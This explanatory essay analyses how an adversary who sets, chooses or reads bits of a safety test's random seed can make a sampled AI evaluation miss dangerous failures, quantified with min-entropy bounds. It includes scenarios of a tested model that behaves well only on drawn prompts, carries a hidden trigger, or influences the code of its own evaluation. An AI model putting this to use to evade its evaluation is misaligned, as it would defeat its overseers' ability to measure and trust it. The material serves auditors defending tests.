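# How partial control of the random seed weakens a sampled test, counted in bits of min-entropy

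## What does the seed of a test decide, and how is its unpredictability measured?

Nobody can try an AI system on every prompt a user might send, so many safety tests use a sample. A program draws thousands of prompts from a large pool, the system answers them, and the auditor uses the failures to estimate how often the system would fail over the whole pool. This inference holds only if the draw was random. The program computes the complete list of prompts from a short string of random bits, called the seed. Someone who can set or learn part of the seed can partly control or predict which prompts are drawn, without changing the pool or the scoring. How much this can raise the chance of a misleading test depends on how many bits of the seed the person controls or knows. The standard way to count these bits is min-entropy, a measure of unpredictability that cryptographers and complexity theorists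 use for imperfect sources of randomness.

### A test with a 128-bit seed

Suppose an auditor tests a system on prompts from a pool of one million. A public function, the generator, turns a seed of m = 128 bits into a list of n = 10,000 test prompts, which may include repeats. The system fails badly on 1,000 of the million prompts, for example by giving working instructions for a weapon. These 1,000 prompts form the dangerous set, and an honestly drawn prompt lies in it with probability p = 0.001, the base rate. The auditor runs the test to find out which prompts are dangerous and how many there are, since they know neither.

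An honest test of this size contains ten dangerous prompts on average. The probability that it contains none, the miss probability, is (1 − p)^n = 0.999^10,000, or about 4.5 × 10^-5: one test in 22,000. (The figures for this example are worked arithmetic, not published measurements.)

There are 2^128 possible seeds, about 3.4 × 10^38. Once the auditor has chosen a system and a generator, each seed determines one list of prompts, and each list determines one result. But a system that picks its words at random may answer the same prompt well one day and badly the next, so the same list could give different results. To keep one result per seed, the auditor can define failure as a property of the prompt, as above, or have the seed determine the system's random choices too.

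Every question about the result therefore sorts the seeds into two piles. "The test contains no dangerous prompt" is true of roughly 1.5 × 10^34 seeds and false of all the others. Such a set of seeds is an event. "The measured failure rate is less than half the true one" is another event, and so is "prompt number 417,202 is in the test". The nominal probability of an event is its probability when the seed is uniform, meaning that all 2^128 values are equally likely, and unknown to the adversary. It is simply the number of seeds in the set divided by 2^128. (The count of 1.5 × 10^34 takes for granted that the generator spreads the seeds over the lists about as evenly as 10,000 separate honest draws would. That is an assumption about the generator, and it needs its own defence.)

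An adversary who tampers only with the seed can change how likely the test is to draw from each pile, but not which pile a seed belongs to.

### Who might set or learn part of the seed

An auditor who states that a dangerous set of base rate 0.001 would escape the test once in 22,000 times is assuming that the seed is uniform and independent of the system. Even if the seed is perfectly uniform, the developer, or the system itself, might learn all of it in advance. The system could then behave well on the 10,000 test prompts, which make up at most 1 per cent of the pool, and fail on the rest, and the test would report no failures.

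The usual protection is to fix everything else before the seed is drawn. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes this order for an audit that several parties want to check. The parties fix the generator, the model and the evaluation rules, and only then does a future public value, such as a designated lottery draw, select the prompts. That value must be unpredictable, and no participant can have a feasible and worthwhile way to steer it. Older practice outside machine learning follows the same order. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) cites RFC 3797, a procedure for choosing committee members in which the organisers publish the pool before the announced random inputs exist. It also cites a scheme in which an auditor publishes a statement and later computes the seed by hashing that statement with a fresh value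 from the public randomness beacon of NIST, the US standards institute.

Without such a procedure, several parties may be able to influence the seed. If it combines inputs from several people, the last to contribute may already have seen the other inputs. Whoever runs the test may also pick the seed alone. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* points out that in TRUCE, a scheme for keeping test data private, the auditor uses its own randomness to choose which items to open, and outsiders cannot re-check the selection. This does not weaken the test if the auditor is honest, but the public has only the auditor's word that the selection was random.

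The tested model may also be a party if it writes prompts for the pool or code for the test. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic reports that its staff used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the tools that measure it in this way, but it did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in the model. The remark concerns evaluation infrastructure in general, but such infrastructure ordinarily includes the code that draws a seed and passes it to a generator, and a model that edits this code has at least the opportunity to influence the seed.

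### Min-entropy

Let S be the seed as the adversary sees it, a random string whose values need not be equally likely. Its min-entropy is

H_min(S) = −log2 ( max over s of Pr[S = s] ),

that is, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the likeliest seed. NIST's *min entropy*, a glossary entry, gives the same formula and describes it as a worst-case measure of unpredictability. It has a plain reading in terms of guessing. An adversary with one guess does best to name the likeliest seed, and *On the Key-Uncertainty of Quantum Ciphers* notes that this guess is right with probability 2^(−H_min). The number of bits lost, k, is the seed length minus the min-entropy, here 128 − H_min.

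For a uniform seed every value has probability 2^-128, so the min-entropy is 128 bits and k = 0.

Suppose an adversary sets 20 of the 128 positions and fair coin flips set the other 108. Only 2^108 seeds remain possible, each with probability 2^-108, so the min-entropy is 108 bits and k = 20. Shaltiel's *An introduction to randomness extractors* calls such a string a bit-fixing source and shows that the same description fits a leak, where the adversary reads part of the seed but cannot change it. In its example, an eavesdropper learns half the bits of a secret key. Given what the eavesdropper has seen, those bits are constant and the rest are still random. So an adversary who reads 20 positions of an otherwise perfect seed also has k = 20, and one who sets 20 positions and reads 10 others has k = 30. The two kinds of loss add up, but a leak matters only if the adversary can still act on it,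 for instance by choosing where the system will misbehave.

A seed can lose a bit of min-entropy without any single position in the string being fixed. For any yes-or-no function of the seed, one of the two answers holds for at least half of all seeds. A seed drawn uniformly from that group has lost at most one bit of min-entropy, yet the answer is certain. Shaltiel makes this observation about strings of any length. If the function is the parity of all 128 bits, each bit taken alone is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so an auditor who checked the positions one by one would find nothing wrong.

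The third case is bias, where small biases in single bits add up over the length of the seed. Suppose the 128 bits are independent but each is a 1 with probability 0.51, as might happen with a slightly biased hardware source. The most likely seed is then all ones, with probability 0.51^128, or about 2^-124.3, so the min-entropy is 124.3 bits and k is 3.7. If each bit is a 1 with probability 0.6, the most likely seed has probability 2^-94.3, and k rises to 33.7.

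The same analysis covers all these seeds because, to know what can happen with a source of given min-entropy, it is enough to study the flat sources, which are uniform over some set of values. Benny Chor and Oded Goldreich, who introduced the model behind min-entropy, used this fact in the 1980s. A seed that has lost k bits (for whole k) behaves like a mixture of seeds, each uniform over 2^(128−k) values. A biased seed is therefore at worst as bad as one that an adversary has confined to a set of that size.

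A seed's min-entropy depends on how the seed was produced and what the adversary knows about it, so it can't be determined from the finished string alone. Even a string with equal numbers of zeros and ones has no min-entropy for an adversary who holds a copy. Statistical tests of the output are therefore weak evidence of min-entropy. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026), a study of randomness as a point of attack in machine learning, warns that secure and insecure generators can pass the same test suites.

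### Why the average is the wrong measure

The better-known measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy,

H(S) = sum over s of Pr[S = s] · log2 ( 1 / Pr[S = s] ).

Shannon entropy is the average of log2(1/Pr[S = s]) over all seeds, while min-entropy is the smallest value of that quantity. The two are equal when all possible seeds are equally likely, as with the 20 fixed bits. Otherwise, Shannon entropy can be much larger than min-entropy.

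Suppose a bug makes the test program use a default seed, known to the adversary, in one run out of 128, and that in every other run the 128-bit seed is uniform. The most likely seed then has probability 1/128, or 2^-7, so the min-entropy is 7 bits and k = 121. The Shannon entropy is about 127.07 bits, so an auditor using that measure would find a loss of less than one bit and might reasonably disregard it.

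Consider an event of nominal probability 2^-20, about one in a million, and suppose that it contains the default seed. Its probability is now

1/128 + (127/128) · 2^-20 ≈ 0.0078,

or nearly 0.8 per cent, some 8,000 times the nominal value. In the running example, if the default seed happens to give a test without dangerous prompts, the miss probability climbs from one in 22,000 to one in 127. An adversary who knows the dangerous set and may choose the default would have to try only about 22,000 values, on average, to find one that does this.

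The table sets the two measures side by side for the seeds considered so far; the figures are again worked arithmetic.

| Seed of 128 bits | Probability of the likeliest value | Bits of min-entropy lost (k) | Bits of Shannon entropy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2^-128 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 positions fixed, the rest fair | 2^-108 | 20 | 20 |
| Each bit a 1 with probability 0.51 | 2^-124.3 | 3.7 | 0.04 |
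| Each bit a 1 with probability 0.6 | 2^-94.3 | 33.7 | 3.7 |
| Default value with probability 1/128, otherwise uniform | 2^-7 | 121 | 0.93 |

The bug barely lowers the Shannon entropy because Shannon entropy is an average that weights each seed by its probability. A single value that turns up with probability q can lower the average by at most about 128 · q bits, which is one bit for q = 1/128, however disastrous that value may be. But the test's guarantee concerns rare bad draws. The auditor has promised that one will happen less than once in 22,000 times, and an extra chance of one in 128 is about 170 times that limit.

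The same bug barely affects events that were already likely. An event with a nominal probability of 50 per cent rises to 50.4 per cent if it contains the default seed. Another common measure, ε-closeness, is therefore also unsuitable here. In Shaltiel's definition, two distributions are ε-close if the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most ε. The faulty seed is 1/128-close to uniform. That difference of 0.8 percentage points is negligible for an event with a probability near 50 per cent, but it is too coarse a bound to be useful for an event that was supposed to have probability 2^-20. A guarantee about rare draws requires a limit on the factor by which a probability can grow, which min-entropy provides.

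The contrast is clearer when the seed loses exactly one bit under each measure. If it loses one bit of min-entropy, no seed is more than twice as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution, so no event can become more than twice as likely either. A short calculation (not a published result) shows that losing one bit of Shannon entropy can raise an event's probability from a nominal 2^-20 to about 6.8 per cent. To achieve this, the adversary draws the seed uniformly from inside the event with that higher probability, and uniformly from outside it otherwise.

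Textbook examples usually go to the opposite extreme, with a source that is nearly always constant. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) considers a string of n bits that is all zeros with probability 0.99 and uniform otherwise. Its Shannon entropy grows by about 0.01 bits per bit of length, while its min-entropy stays below 0.015 bits however long the string is. Trevisan and Roch (2005), in *Notes for Lecture 17*, use a string that departs from all zeros with probability only 2^-100. Its Shannon entropy also grows in proportion to the length, but so slowly that both measures are practically zero at 128 bits and differ noticeably only for extremely long strings. The buggy seed above is more worrying for an auditor, because its Shannon entropy looks almost perfect.

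Shaltiel explains Shannon entropy as the average information in a source over many independent samples, and min-entropy as the worst case for a single sample. *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026), a review of hardware sources, likewise says that Shannon entropy bounds the worst case only in the asymptotic limit. A safety test commonly draws one seed and computes all 10,000 prompts from it, so it takes only one sample, and a bad seed will not average out over the prompts.

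Min-entropy depends only on the probability of the likeliest value. *On the Key-Uncertainty of Quantum Ciphers* gives two distributions that both have min-entropy 1, although their Shannon entropies are 1 and 1.5. A fair coin and a three-way draw with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 are such a pair. The three-way draw is harder to predict, but min-entropy does not reflect the difference. So k can overstate how much a flawed seed raises the probability of a particular event. The 121 bits lost in the buggy seed describe the worst case, the event consisting of the default seed alone, whose probability rose from 2^-128 to 2^-7. The probability of the event that nominally had probability 2^-20 rose by a factor of only about 2^13. An auditor who knows exactly how a seed is flawed can calculate the increase for a given event instead of relying on k, but it is not safe to assume a loss smaller than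 k when only a bound on the flaw is known.

### Where the measure comes from

Min-entropy entered computer science because randomised algorithms assume perfect coin tosses, which physical devices do not deliver. John von Neumann showed in 1951 how to get fair bits from a coin of unknown bias, provided that the tosses are independent. In the 1980s Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani studied sources in which each bit is only somewhat unpredictable given the earlier ones. In *Unbiased Bits from Sources of Weak Randomness and Probabilistic Communication Complexity* (1985), Chor and Goldreich instead considered sources that output whole strings, requiring only, in the words of their abstract, that "no single string is too probable". According to a 2006 note on the paper's web page, this is now called the min-entropy model. Shaltiel, in *Recent Developments in Explicit Constructions of Extractors*,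 credits the general form to David Zuckerman, who proposed in 1990 to measure the randomness in any source by its min-entropy. Engineering standards now use the measure too. NIST's *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions* (2025), which completes a series on generating random bits, requires entropy sources to meet SP 800-90B, an earlier document in the series that defines min-entropy by the same formula.

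## How much can k bits change the probability of an event?

The limit of a factor of two for one lost bit of min-entropy extends to larger losses: a loss of k bits can multiply the probability of an event by at most 2^k. How close an adversary comes to that factor depends a great deal on timing. Against a good generator, someone who fixes ten bits before the rest of the seed exists gains almost nothing, while someone who sets the same ten bits last gains nearly the full factor of 1,024. (Figures for the running example are again worked arithmetic, as are all other numbers here that carry no source.)

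### The bound and its proof

Write μ(E) = |E| / 2^m for the nominal probability of an event E. If the seed has lost k bits, every single seed has probability at most 2^-(m−k). Summing over the seeds in E gives

P(E) = sum over s in E of Pr[S = s] ≤ |E| · 2^-(m−k) = 2^k · μ(E).

The bound holds for any generator, pool and tested system, because they affect the sum only by determining which seeds belong to E.

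In the running example, the nominal miss probability is 4.5 × 10^-5. Losing ten bits can raise it to at most 4.6 per cent. The bound reaches 100 per cent at a loss of 14.4 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 22,000, and beyond that it no longer limits the miss probability.

An adversary who can choose the distribution freely can always reach the bound. If μ(E) is at most 2^-k, the adversary gives every seed in E the highest permitted probability, 2^-(m−k), and spreads the remainder evenly over the other seeds. Then P(E) is exactly 2^k · μ(E). If μ(E) is larger than 2^-k, the adversary can draw the seed only from E, which makes E certain. So an auditor who knows k but not how the seed lost min-entropy cannot prove a smaller factor.

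For events that are nominally almost certain, the bound is more useful when applied to the complement. The running test has a nominal probability of 99.995 per cent of containing at least one dangerous prompt, and after a loss of ten bits the probability is still at least 95.4 per cent. But a single bit can make an event with nominal probability one half certain or impossible.

The same sum also bounds averages. Dodis and Yu (2012), in *Overcoming Weak Expectations*, prove that for any nonnegative function f of the seed, the average of f under a seed that has lost k bits is at most 2^k times its average under a uniform seed. This covers a system that picks its words at random. Let f(s) be the probability that the system gets through the test drawn from seed s without a failure. The average of f is then the probability of a clean result, so the bound applies even if the seed does not fix the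 system's random choices.

A slightly different version suits a seed that is sound except for a few values that turn up much too often. Let B be a set of seeds with total probability at most β, and let every seed outside B have probability at most 2^-(m−k). The seeds of E that lie in B contribute at most β to P(E), and the others contribute at most 2^k · μ(E) as before, so

P(E) ≤ 2^k · μ(E) + β.

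For the buggy program with the default seed, k is 121 and the plain bound is useless. If B contains only the default seed, β is 1/128, k is 0, and the new bound is μ(E) + 1/128, which is very nearly the true probability of any event that contains that seed. But no event's bound can be lower than β, so an auditor who wants to keep a miss probability near 4.5 × 10^-5 needs a β well under that figure.

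### Fixing bits before the rest exist

Take a developer who writes 20 of the 128 positions into the code, after which fair coins decide the other 108. Let C be the set of seeds that agree with the developer's 20 bits. It has 2^(m−k) members, all equally likely, so

P(E) = |E ∩ C| / 2^(m−k) ≤ |E| / 2^(m−k) = 2^k · μ(E).

Equality holds only if every seed in E is also in C. The developer could have written any of 2^k settings, which divide the seeds into 2^k groups of equal size. The average of P(E) over the settings is therefore μ(E), so the developer can gain only if E is spread unevenly over the groups.

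A generator that mixes well spreads E very evenly across the groups. We can model this by assuming that each seed belongs to E independently with probability μ. Each group holds 2^108 seeds, of which about 1.5 × 10^28 give a test without dangerous prompts. That count varies randomly by about its square root, 1.2 × 10^14. Even the best of the million settings then raises the miss probability by less than one part in ten trillion, although the bound allows it to reach 1. A real generator is one fixed function, so an auditor who relies on this result is assuming that the generator behaves like the model.

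The gain becomes noticeable when few free bits remain. If the seed has only 32 bits and the developer fixes 20 of them, each group holds 4,096 seeds, of which 0.19 are bad on average. Among the million groups, the one with the most bad seeds will contain about five. A developer who finds that group raises the miss probability to 0.12 per cent, about 27 times the nominal value.

If a generator mixes its seed poorly, fixing k bits can raise an event's probability by the full factor of 2^k, even when the seed is long. Dodis and Yu mention a generator whose first output bit copies its first seed bit, so fixing that seed bit also fixes the output bit. A test would have the same weakness if its generator read the number of the first prompt directly from the first 20 bits of the seed. Fixing those bits raises a chosen prompt's chance of coming first from 2^-20 to 1, a gain of exactly 2^20. The other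 9,999 prompts are as random as before, so the developer hardly changes the probability that the test misses a dangerous set of 1,000 prompts.

### Setting bits last, or choosing among whole seeds

An adversary who sees the other bits first can adapt to them. This might be the last of several people to contribute to the seed. Write the seed as a pair (a, r), where r consists of m−k fair bits and the adversary chooses the k bits of a after seeing r. The adversary can bring about E whenever some a puts (a, r) into E. Each r for which such an a exists accounts for at least one seed in E, and different values of r account for different seeds. At most |E| of the 2^(m−k) values of r are therefore of this kind, so

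P(E) ≤ |E| / 2^(m−k) = 2^k · μ(E).

Equality holds if no value of r has more than one seed in E. With a generator that mixes well, r leaves the adversary 2^k candidate seeds, each of which lies in E with probability μ, more or less independently. The adversary then succeeds with probability about

1 − (1 − μ)^(2^k).

For ten bits this is 4.5 per cent, against a bound of 4.6 per cent. The attack needs little computation. An adversary who knows the dangerous set derives a test from each of the 1,024 candidate seeds and checks its prompts against the set, which takes about ten million look-ups in total. With twenty bits, the search would take about ten billion look-ups, still feasible on an ordinary computer, and the adversary would be practically certain to find a test that misses the set. The adversary gains nothing if the generator ignores the chosen bits, but an auditor would be unlikely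 to want such a generator.

Some adversaries cannot set any individual bit but can reject a whole seed and ask for another. Let the adversary see 2^k complete seeds, each uniform, and keep one. A particular string can become the final seed only if it is among the candidates, which happens with probability at most 2^k · 2^-m. The seed has therefore lost at most k bits, and the bound applies again, even if the candidates depend on one another. If they are independent, and the adversary keeps a member of E whenever there is one, the formula above is exact:

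P(E) = 1 − (1 − μ)^(2^k).

This time the independence comes from the separate draws, so the result does not depend on how well the generator mixes. The number of candidates can also be any whole number, not just a power of two. For example, ten draws count as log2(10), or about 3.3 bits.

Choosing among independent seeds therefore always comes close to the bound. Since (1 − μ)^N is at most e^(−Nμ), the probability of success with N = 2^k seeds is at least 1 − 1/e (63 per cent) of the smaller of 1 and 2^k · μ. The table gives the miss probability in the running example for a 128-bit seed and a generator that mixes well.

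| Bits k | Fixed before the rest exist | Set last, or best of 2^k seeds | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045% | 0.0090% | 0.0090% |
| 5 | 0.0045% | 0.144% | 0.145% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| 14 | 0.0045% | 52% | 74% |
| 16 | 0.0045% | 95% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.0045% | practically 100% | 100% |

A bit that an adversary can set last weakens an auditor's test much more than a bit that has been stuck at zero since the program was written, although both lower the min-entropy by one bit. If the auditor does not know which kind of bit it is, the bound is the safe figure to use.

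### Reading bits without changing them

If an adversary reads k bits but cannot influence them, the seed stays uniform, and the probability of any event chosen beforehand stays at μ(E). The adversary's own estimate does change. Given a leak value z, the conditional probability P(E | z) may be as high as 2^k · μ(E), but for other values it is lower, and

sum over z of Pr[z] · P(E | z) = μ(E).

A developer whose system has a fixed dangerous set may learn from a leak whether the test is likely to find that set, but the leak doesn't change how often the test finds it. If the developer can ask for another seed after learning that the test is likely to find the set, the developer is choosing seeds as well as reading them, and the count for choosing among whole seeds applies.

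The leak becomes dangerous when the adversary decides after reading it where the system will misbehave. There is then a separate event E_z for each leak value z, for instance "the test misses the dangerous set that the adversary picks on seeing z". Suppose each of these events has nominal probability at most μ. The adversary succeeds if the leak takes some value z and the seed lies in the matching E_z, so

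P(success) = sum over z of Pr[Z = z and S in E_z] ≤ sum over z of μ(E_z) ≤ 2^k · μ.

The middle step is a union bound: it drops the condition Z = z and adds up the probabilities of all 2^k events.

This bound, too, can be nearly tight. Suppose the million prompts are divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000, and the adversary can make the system fail on any one block, for example with a hidden trigger. The test misses a given block with probability 0.0045 per cent, and at least one of the thousand with probability 4.4 per cent. An accomplice who knows the whole seed could send the adversary the number of a missed block, or zero if there is none. This message has 1,001 possible values, just under ten bits, and it raises the adversary's chance of success from 0.0045 to 4.4 per cent, close to the union bound of 4.5 per cent.

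Leaking the bits at ten fixed positions of the seed would have made almost no difference, at least with a good generator, because the other 118 bits would still be random and the miss probability of every block would be almost unchanged. The ten damaging bits are a summary that someone computed from the full seed and tailored to the blocks. An auditor who finds a leak should therefore ask who or what produced it, as well as how many bits it contains.

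### Description length, max-information and averages

The union bound over leak values is a known result in statistics. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies analysts who use the results of earlier tests on a dataset to choose the next hypothesis to test on it. The dataset corresponds to the seed, and the earlier results correspond to the leak. For each possible result y, let R(y) be the set of datasets on which the next step goes wrong, and suppose each R(y) has probability at most β₀. Theorem 9 bounds the probability that the next step goes wrong by |Y| · β₀, where |Y| is the number of possible results. If the results can be written in k bits, this is at most 2^k · β₀. The theorem holds for any distribution of the data, so it also covers a seed that is already biased.

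Counting the possible values can overstate a leak that is noisy. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, replace the count with a quantity called maximal leakage, which in bits is

L = log2 ( sum over z of max over s of Pr[Z = z | S = s] ).

They prove that the probability of success is at most 2^L times the largest nominal probability among the events E_z. L is at most the logarithm of the number of leak values, so the description-length theorem is a special case. Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2019) give a short proof in *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error*. By Bayes' rule, a leak value z multiplies the probability of any seed, and therefore of E_z, by at most max over s of Pr[Z = z | S = s] / Pr[Z = z]. Weighting each factor by Pr[Z = z] and summing over z gives 2^L.

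Esposito and colleagues give the example of a fair bit that fails to arrive with probability α, in which case the receiver learns only that it is missing. The maximal leakage is log2(2 − α). If half of all bits go missing, each bit sent leaks 0.58 bits, and an adversary who tries to read ten positions over such a channel gains a factor of at most 58 instead of 1,024.

Dwork and colleagues also define max-information as the smallest k for which no leak value makes any seed more than 2^k times as likely as it was before. By their Theorem 13, any event that concerns the seed and the leak together is at most 2^k times as likely as it would be if the two were drawn independently, each from its own distribution. An approximate version permits an additive β, as in the bound for faulty seeds above. If the leak consists of k raw positions of a uniform seed, the max-information is exactly k.

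For other leaks, max-information can be far larger than the length of the message. Consider a one-bit alarm that sounds when the test misses a certain dangerous set. It sounds in only one run out of 22,000, but when it does, each seed that is still possible becomes 22,000 times as likely, so the max-information is 14.4 bits. Description length gives the right answer here, a factor of two, because the alarm has only two values. Approximate max-information gives almost the same answer if β is 4.5 × 10^-5, enough to cover the probability that the alarm sounds.

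Dwork and colleagues show that a message with |Y| possible values has β-approximate max-information of at most log2(|Y|/β). They note that deriving the description-length theorem from this result weakens its bound from |Y| · β₀ to 2 · √(|Y| · β₀). For a ten-bit leak in the running example, the bound rises from 4.6 to 43 per cent. So for short leaks, an auditor gets a tighter bound by counting the possible values directly. Max-information is useful when a message has too many possible values for counting to help but depends only weakly on the seed, as a long log file might.

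Mutual information is not a safe measure of the leak here, although most people would choose it. It is the average amount by which the leak lowers the Shannon entropy of the seed, and an average can hide rare cases in which the leak does great harm, just as it can hide rare bad cases in the seed itself. Dwork and colleagues note that k bits of mutual information allow a bad event of nominal probability δ to happen with probability k / (2 · log2(1/δ)). For one bit and δ = 4.5 × 10^-5, this is 3.5 per cent, whereas a one-bit message could at most double δ to 0.009 per cent.

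Suppose the seeds are divided into 22,000 sets of equal size, and the adversary wins by naming the set that contains the seed. The leak gives the number of the right set, 14.4 bits, in one run out of 14.4, and nothing in the others. The average leak is one bit, but the adversary wins 6.9 per cent of the time. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, prove that the probability of winning is at most (I + 1) / log2(1/δ), where I is the mutual information, provided that the event has nominal probability at most δ for every value of the leak. With I = 1 and δ = 1/22,000, this limit is 13.9 per cent. Issa and colleagues lower it to 10.2 per cent by solving an equation for the probability itself. Even the lower limit allows an average leak of one bit to increase the probability more than two-thousandfold.

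### Adding up bits set and bits read

An adversary may do both. Let the final seed have lost a bits because someone set them or chose among candidates, and let the adversary also read a message of b bits before deciding where the system will fail. Each event E_z now has probability at most 2^a · μ, since the seed is no longer uniform. The union bound over the 2^b messages does not need a uniform seed, so

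P(success) ≤ 2^b · 2^a · μ = 2^(a+b) · μ.

An adversary can gain the full a + b bits by fixing the first a bits of the seed at zero and reading the next b bits, z. Let E_z be the set of seeds that begin with a zeros followed by z. Each E_z has nominal probability 2^-(a+b), but the adversary always succeeds by choosing the E_z that matches the bits it read.

Only the bits the adversary uses to shape the event count towards b. Suppose an adversary sets ten bits of the seed after reading the other 118. If the dangerous set was fixed beforehand, the factor is still 2^10, because the adversary used the 118 bits only to choose the ten. If the adversary can also change the dangerous set in response to the seed, the 118 bits count as well, and no guarantee remains.

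Dodis and Yu use a definition that accounts for both kinds of loss in one number. For each leak value, they take the probability of the most likely seed given that value. They then average these probabilities over the leak and take minus the base-2 logarithm of the average. A seed with a bits set and b bits read keeps at least m − a − b bits by this measure, and the difference between m and the number of bits kept can be used as k in the bound.

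Leaks often come in stages, with the adversary choosing each request based on what has already leaked. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for max-information, the bits from successive stages add up, and so do the values of β. This requires the bound for each stage to hold for every outcome of the earlier stages and for every distribution of the data.

A made-up example shows what goes wrong without it. A debugging tool prints the whole seed if the user enters the seed's correct 20-bit check value, and otherwise prints nothing. If the seed is uniform and the user chooses the value in advance, the tool prints the seed in about one run in a million, so it appears to leak zero bits with β = 2^-20. A second program prints the 20-bit check value. Adding the two losses gives 20 bits, but someone who uses both programs learns all 128 bits of the seed. The sum is wrong because the tool's figure holds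 for a uniform seed but not for one whose check value is already known to match the value entered.

Maximal leakage avoids this problem because the only feature of the seed's distribution that affects it is which seeds are possible. Esposito and colleagues use that property to prove that maximal leakage adds up over stages. For the debugging tool it is 108 bits, which gives the correct total of 20 + 108 = 128. The problem also occurs in differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one record in a dataset barely changes the distribution of the output. Approximate differential privacy permits a small probability of failure. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage*, describe earlier work which found that an arbitrary mixture of approximately private steps and steps with short outputs carries no guarantee, although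 each kind does on its own.

### The same loss in cryptography

Cryptographers meet this problem when a secret key is less random than it should be. Dodis and Yu ask how much security a scheme loses when its m-bit key has lost d bits of min-entropy, and the answer depends on what the attacker is trying to do.

In what Dodis and Yu call unpredictability applications, such as one-way functions, message authentication codes and digital signatures, the attacker has to produce something specific, such as a forged signature. The attacker's probability of success for a given key is never negative, so the bound for averages applies directly. If an attacker breaks a scheme with probability at most ε under a uniform key, the probability is at most 2^d · ε under a key that has lost d bits of min-entropy. Dodis and Yu's example is a one-time authentication code that splits an m-bit key into halves a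 and b and attaches the tag a·x + b, computed in a finite field, to a message x. An attacker can forge a tag with probability 2^-(m/2) if the key is uniform, and with probability at most 2^(d−m/2) if it has lost d bits. With a 128-bit key and 20 bits lost, the limit rises from 2^-64 to 2^-44. Earlier papers had proved results of this kind by separate, more complicated arguments.

In indistinguishability applications, the attacker tries to tell two cases apart, and success is measured by the margin over a coin toss. That margin can be positive for some keys and negative for others, so it may average to zero under a uniform key. Multiplying that average by 2^d still gives zero, even though the scheme may be insecure under the weakened key. Dodis and Yu demonstrate this with the one-time pad, which adds a random key to the message bit by bit and is perfectly secure when the key is uniform. If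 the first key bit is always zero, the key loses only one bit of min-entropy, but an attacker can read the first bit of every message and tell apart any two messages that differ there.

For quantities that can take either sign, they prove a weaker bound:

|average of f under the flawed key| ≤ √( 2^d · average of f² under a uniform key ).

The square-root bound helps only if the average of f² is small, so that the attacker's margin is small for nearly every key, and not just on average because positive and negative values cancel. This holds for some common forms of encryption and for functions that look random on randomly chosen inputs, but not for the one-time pad or pseudorandom generators. The bound needs only collision entropy, which measures how unlikely two independent draws of the key are to coincide and is never smaller than min-entropy. Skorski (2017), in *Optimal Overcoming Weak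 Expectations*, shows that a smoothed form of collision entropy is both sufficient and necessary for the applications this bound covers.

A sampled safety test involves quantities of both kinds. The miss probability, like the probability of a forgery, is never negative, so the plain factor of 2^k holds. The error in the measured failure rate is like the coin-toss margin, since overestimates and underestimates cancel on average under a uniform seed. In the running example, the number of dangerous prompts in the test averages 10, with a standard deviation of 3.2. An adversary who picks the better of two seeds removes one bit of min-entropy and lowers that average to about 8.2. The plain factor cannot bound this shift, because multiplying an average error of zero by 2^k still gives zero. The square-root bound limits the shift to √2 · 3.2, or about 4.5 prompts in either direction.

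## Can an adversary bring a rare dangerous prompt into the test, or keep it out?

A loss of k bits can multiply the probability of an event by at most 2^k, but no similar limit stops a rare event from becoming even rarer. An adversary who wants one particular prompt to come up in a given draw needs many bits, while one who wants to keep a small dangerous set out of that draw needs a tiny fraction of a bit. The effect on a whole test depends on whether the adversary can influence one seed or each of the 10,000 draws separately. (Figures without a source are again worked arithmetic.)

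### Raising or lowering the chance of a single draw

Suppose the test draws one prompt from the pool of a million, and only one prompt in the pool is dangerous, a base rate of 10^-6. After a loss of ten bits of min-entropy, the probability of drawing that prompt is at most 2^10 · 10^-6, or about one in a thousand. An adversary who picks the best of 1,024 independent seeds for the draw almost reaches this bound.

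In a long test, ten bits of control can make a rare prompt almost certain to appear. An honest test of 10,000 prompts contains the given prompt with probability 1 per cent, so the bound already reaches 100 per cent. An adversary who can choose among 1,024 complete tests will fail to find one containing the prompt only about once in 28,000 attempts. A competitor who knows that the system fails on this prompt could use this control to get it into the auditor's test, which would raise the measured failure rate to at least 10^-4, a hundred times the true one.

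To see how far an adversary can lower a probability, apply the bound to the complement. A safe prompt has nominal probability 1 − p, which can grow at most 2^k-fold, so

P(dangerous prompt) ≥ 1 − 2^k · (1 − p).

The right-hand side is positive only if p is greater than 1 − 2^-k. The base rate must therefore be above one half if one bit is lost, and above 99.9 per cent if ten are lost. So the formula gives no protection for any set that an auditor would call rare.

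A better proof would not help, because the adversary really can exclude the set. It is enough to draw the seed uniformly from those that lead to a safe prompt. These seeds are a share 1 − p of the total, so each becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely, and the loss is

k = log2 ( 1 / (1 − p) ).

To keep the draw out of the dangerous set, an adversary must reduce the seed's min-entropy by 0.0014 bits at a base rate of p = 0.001, and by about a thousandth of that at p = 10^-6. Forcing the draw into the set requires a reduction of log2(1/p), which is about 10 bits at p = 0.001 and 20 bits at p = 10^-6. At p = 0.001, forcing the draw into the set takes about 7,000 times as many bits as keeping it out.

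### Influence on every prompt, or on the whole test

If each prompt has its own independent seed, the min-entropy losses add up. Excluding the dangerous set from all 10,000 draws at p = 0.001 requires a loss of 10,000 · 0.00144, or 14.4 bits. The bound for a single global seed reaches 100 per cent at exactly this loss, since n · log2(1/(1 − p)) = log2(1/(1 − p)^n). A clean test therefore requires the same total loss under both designs, but an adversary may find it much easier to cause that loss under one of them.

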